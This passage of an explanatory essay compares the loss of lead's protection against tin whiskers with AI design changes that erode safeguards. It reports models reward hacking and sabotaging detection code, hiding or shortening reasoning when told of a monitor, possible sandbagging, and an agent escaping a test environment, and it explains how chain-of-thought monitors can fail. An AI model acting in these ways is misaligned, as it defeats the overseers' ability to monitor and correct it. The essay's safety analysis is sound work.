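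OpenAI admits that the checks missed the problem, so the evidence for that is strong. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part and doesn't describe retraining the model without each one in turn to see which mattered.

### Reward hacking that spread

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to write a working program may instead make the program quit in a way the automatic checker counts as a pass. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied what else a model learns when it learns to do this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

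Researchers trained a pretrained model further on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied RL to real coding tasks on which they knew these tricks would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which its training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently.

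This case fits the argument less well, because nobody removed a protection. Cerium is a closer comparison. Solder makers considered adding it to toughen joints, but it made whiskers grow. In both cases, something added for one purpose had a harmful effect elsewhere. The researchers also arranged for the model to learn the tricks, so the 12% doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces sabotage.

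One of their remedies resembles lead more closely. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour didn't develop. The researchers think the instruction breaks the association between cheating and being a badly behaved model in general, which is a plausible but incomplete explanation. An instruction of a few words is easy to lose, even if it has a large protective effect. An engineer who later tidies up the instructions might delete a line that appears to encourage cheating, and find that the model scores just as well on its coding tasks.

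Anthropic's more recent experience suggests that faulty training tasks are a problem outside the laboratory too. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026), the company says it has thousands of RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones helped cause some recent incidents. This doesn't establish that the misbehaviour spread in the way the 2025 experiment describes. With so many environments, checking each one for exploitable flaws is a large job.

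### Readable reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

Written reasoning is the AI example here that is most like lead. Developers use it mainly because it makes models better at hard problems, much as component makers chose tin-lead because it soldered well, and the safety benefit was a side effect.

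Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning is useful to a monitor. A model can't do some tasks without writing its reasoning down, and it often writes its reasoning down even when it doesn't have to. The need to write comes from the architecture. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each token (a word or part of a word) passes once through a stack of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A model with 100 layers, for instance, could carry out roughly 100 steps that depend on one another before it had to write something down.

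That explains why the text contains some of the reasoning, but not why people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues think models write readable text because pretraining on human writing gives them a strong habit of using words as people do. They warn that several changes could end this:

- Much more RL could let the text drift away from plain English, because RL rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow the working.
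- Developers who score the reasoning text directly could teach a model to write text that looks harmless.
- New architectures could let a model do long reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. In the example above, running the same 100 layers four times for each token would allow about 400 steps without any text.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes the same worry among researchers about changes in training procedures and data, and about continued increases in scale.

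Evidence from 2026 suggests that this protection is weakening. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at shaping their reasoning text when instructed to. This was reassuring because a model that can't control the text would also find it hard to disguise its reasoning. The study found less control in models that had gone through more RL. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that both RL and training on text produced by other models can increase this control. It also found that models that predict text better can do more without writing any reasoning, and that some architectural changes have the same effect.

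OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two studies, and its results show how quickly the numbers can change. In OpenAI's safety report, Astra controlled reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens as instructed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), safety researchers say that the model also seems to do less of its reasoning in visible text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that tests of unreleased models by the institute, a British government body, also show several of the properties that monitors depend on becoming weaker.

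Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, but OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to the model's greater general ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, supports this with evidence that better text prediction consistently goes with a greater ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, developers could lose the protection without deciding to change the training regime or architecture. Tin-lead similarly gave less protection as designers moved conductors closer together.

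Some protection remains. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning still worked well in most conditions, and the model couldn't hide reasoning that it needed to write down. The evidence so far mostly concerns tasks that models can do without writing much, but as models improve, they can do harder tasks this way.

### A change nobody intended

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable by mistake. OpenAI discovered that in some of its RL, the models that scored answers could see the reasoning text, so training might have rewarded reasoning that just looked good. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, assesses OpenAI's investigation in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed reasoning text in 8% of the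 RL episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and that its overall measure of how well monitors worked stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery should cause.

The remaining concern is rare behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty scoring affected 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the scoring model marked it down only then, it could learn over a long training run to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning. The overall measure would miss this. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed such remarks.

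In that example, the penalty would affect 1.5 attempts in every 100,000. Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. Its main point still holds, because leading models are trained with so much RL that even a tiny fraction of it might matter. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how much RL is used, because the company treats the figure as commercially sensitive.

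A whisker test on 96 terminals can miss a rare problem in the same way.

### Rules that would change training

The lead ban limited something easy to measure, the concentration of lead in each material, and manufacturers switched to finishes that met the limit but grew more whiskers. AI companies are now discussing limits of their own.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check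 compliance or what would happen if a company didn't comply.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of the perplexity. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects major new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if he is using natural logarithms.

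On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on RL, the later stage of training. 凤凰网 and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give some of the figures for OpenAI's models, using a capability score on which higher is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
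|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning (RL). Kaplan argues that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions.

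Kaplan's argument closely resembles the tin case. A rule aimed at one risk would push developers towards a method with less familiar risks. But the rule could help or harm readable reasoning. OpenAI's November study found that lower perplexity helps models work without written reasoning, so a limit on perplexity should slow the growth of that ability. The same study found that RL can give models more control over the reasoning they do write, so a shift towards RL could make matters worse. Nobody has published an estimate of which effect would be larger.

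The proposal also differs from the lead ban in that the RoHS directive doesn't mention whiskers, whereas OpenAI's limits would depend directly on whether people can still monitor the models. Regulators would have done something similar if they had tied the removal of lead to progress on whisker tests.

Perplexity is also harder to define consistently than lead content. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 16. If the model splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve most of the problem.

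Deliberate evasion is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but subtler ones might go unnoticed.

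Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when the limit rose. By this argument, that would be an especially bad way to change a design, because many untested changes would arrive together, as several smaller ones did in the GPT-4o update.

They still think the limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party administered it, because it would provide more time and companies could improve it later. Kaplan would add measures of what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The measure of evasion seems the most important, because it would make it harder for a company to meet the limit by switching to a method that is more difficult to oversee.

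### Where the comparison fails

Some differences between tin and AI make changes to AI less worrying. Developers can test and withdraw a model far faster than anyone can test or replace a plated part. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The tin-plated relays in the HS 601 satellites were out of reach when they started to fail, years after launch.

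AI developers can also run far more tests than component makers can. By the calculation used earlier for whiskers, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. An AI company can run a short automated test that many times, but a component maker can't inspect three million terminals under a microscope for years.

A company can't always undo a mistake quickly, however. It can't recall a model whose files other people have downloaded. Redwood also notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so an undetected flaw may pass to later models even after the company withdraws the first one. And a rollback helps only if someone notices the problem. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but they wouldn't see a model getting slightly better at hiding its reasoning.

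The greatest disadvantage for AI is that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested, whereas a whisker's growth depends on stress and temperature. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising evaluations. In OpenAI's tests, just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning when it was doing something harmful. OpenAI also concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming on a test. If a model behaves well only in tests, running more of them would not show how it behaves in use.

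Tin researchers also have more theory to work with than AI researchers do. They can't predict which grain will become a whisker, but they know that atoms move along grain boundaries and can estimate how fast a whisker should grow. Kaplan says that AI researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and they can explain from how transformer layers work why long reasoning has to pass through text. But Pachocki says he doesn't know what capabilities the next improvements in perplexity will bring and that current tests may not cover them. No theory predicts how much a new reward signal will change a model's character.

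The old designs also differ in how long they had been used. Tin-lead had been in use for decades when the ban arrived, so the industry gave up a great deal of evidence. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. A model that is a few months old has little service history to lose, which weakens the third step of the argument. But this doesn't make the new model any safer, because developers never had long experience to rely on.

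### What carries over to practice

The most useful lesson is to work out what a change might remove before making it. Component makers in 2000 could have listed what each material did and written "suppresses whiskers" beside lead. An AI developer could likewise list what readable reasoning does, what the reward signal that limits flattery does, and what any instruction that limits the effects of reward hacking does. Korbak and colleagues similarly propose that a developer consider whether to go ahead with a new architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and explain the decision publicly if it releases the model.

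Such a list can contain only the protections that someone has noticed. That is a serious limitation, but researchers had either discussed each hazard in the AI cases above beforehand or could have tested for it.

After the change, developers should repeat the tests for each protection on the finished model, since separately tested changes can interact. Several tools for testing whether a model's reasoning is readable already exist. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures of whether people can follow the text and how much of the reasoning it covers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its main measure. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o failure by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

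A test also needs to be able to detect the problem it is meant to find, which is why one automotive specification requires suppliers to show that their tests can grow whiskers. AI developers can similarly train a model to flatter, cheat or conceal its reasoning, and check that their test catches it. Anthropic's reward-hacking model would be a good candidate. It behaved well in conversations after further training, so a test based only on conversations would pass it, and developers would learn that the test is inadequate.

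If developers repeatedly test models and keep the versions that score best, they may gradually select models that are good at the test rather than at what it is meant to measure. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that using monitors to find and fix flaws in training environments could favour models whose reasoning looks innocent. Keeping some tests out of all training decisions would reduce the problem, but developers would have to resist using them when a release was running late.

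Developers should also keep the old design available. OpenAI could undo its update quickly because it still had the earlier version. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier stage of training if a model's reasoning becomes hard to monitor. After a change of architecture, a company would also need the staff, code and equipment to train a new model in the old way, because the saved model will soon be out of date. Tin-lead plating shows how easily that ability is lost, even for uses where the law still allows the old design.

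Maintaining a second method is expensive, and a company that does so may fall behind its competitors. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and it says the pause came at "a real competitive cost." Shared rules would spread this burden more fairly. Without them, companies will probably keep old versions only as long as customers want them.

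Users need to know when the design has changed. Some component suppliers switched from tin-lead to pure tin without changing the part number. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o under the same name, didn't announce the April update in advance and later admitted that its release notes had too little detail about what had changed. Adding a new version number and a list of known limitations would take developers very little work. The 2025 proposal was for developers to evaluate and report how readable their models' reasoning is. Constantin reports that Europe's code of practice for AI goes further by having them file this information with the EU's AI Office.

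Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from problems that testing has missed, but the first stage has to be large enough to reveal them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Suppose an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week. A full release would harm about 5,000 people in the first week, but a first stage with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case in that time. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 users.

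Even then, someone has to recognise the harm. OpenAI had tried the sycophantic model on a small group of users first, and their approval was part of the reason for releasing it. A short trial would also miss problems that, like whiskers, take time to appear, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The only way to find these is to keep following users after the release. OpenAI has said it will give more weight to expert testers' doubts and block a release over them even when the metrics look good. That would have helped in April 2025. Whether it works as a general rule depends on how often such doubts are wrong, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on that.

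Developers need not keep every protective feature forever. Korbak and colleagues point out that a firm promise not to train a model's reasoning directly would rule out some methods that might make the model much safer. They suggest that a large improvement in behaviour could justify a small loss of readability. They also raise the possibility of hybrid architectures that do some reasoning internally and keep some of it visible, much as a rule could ban lead in solder but allow a little in the finish. A hybrid design would be worth trying only if the visible part contained the reasoning a monitor needs, and developers would have to test this for each new design.
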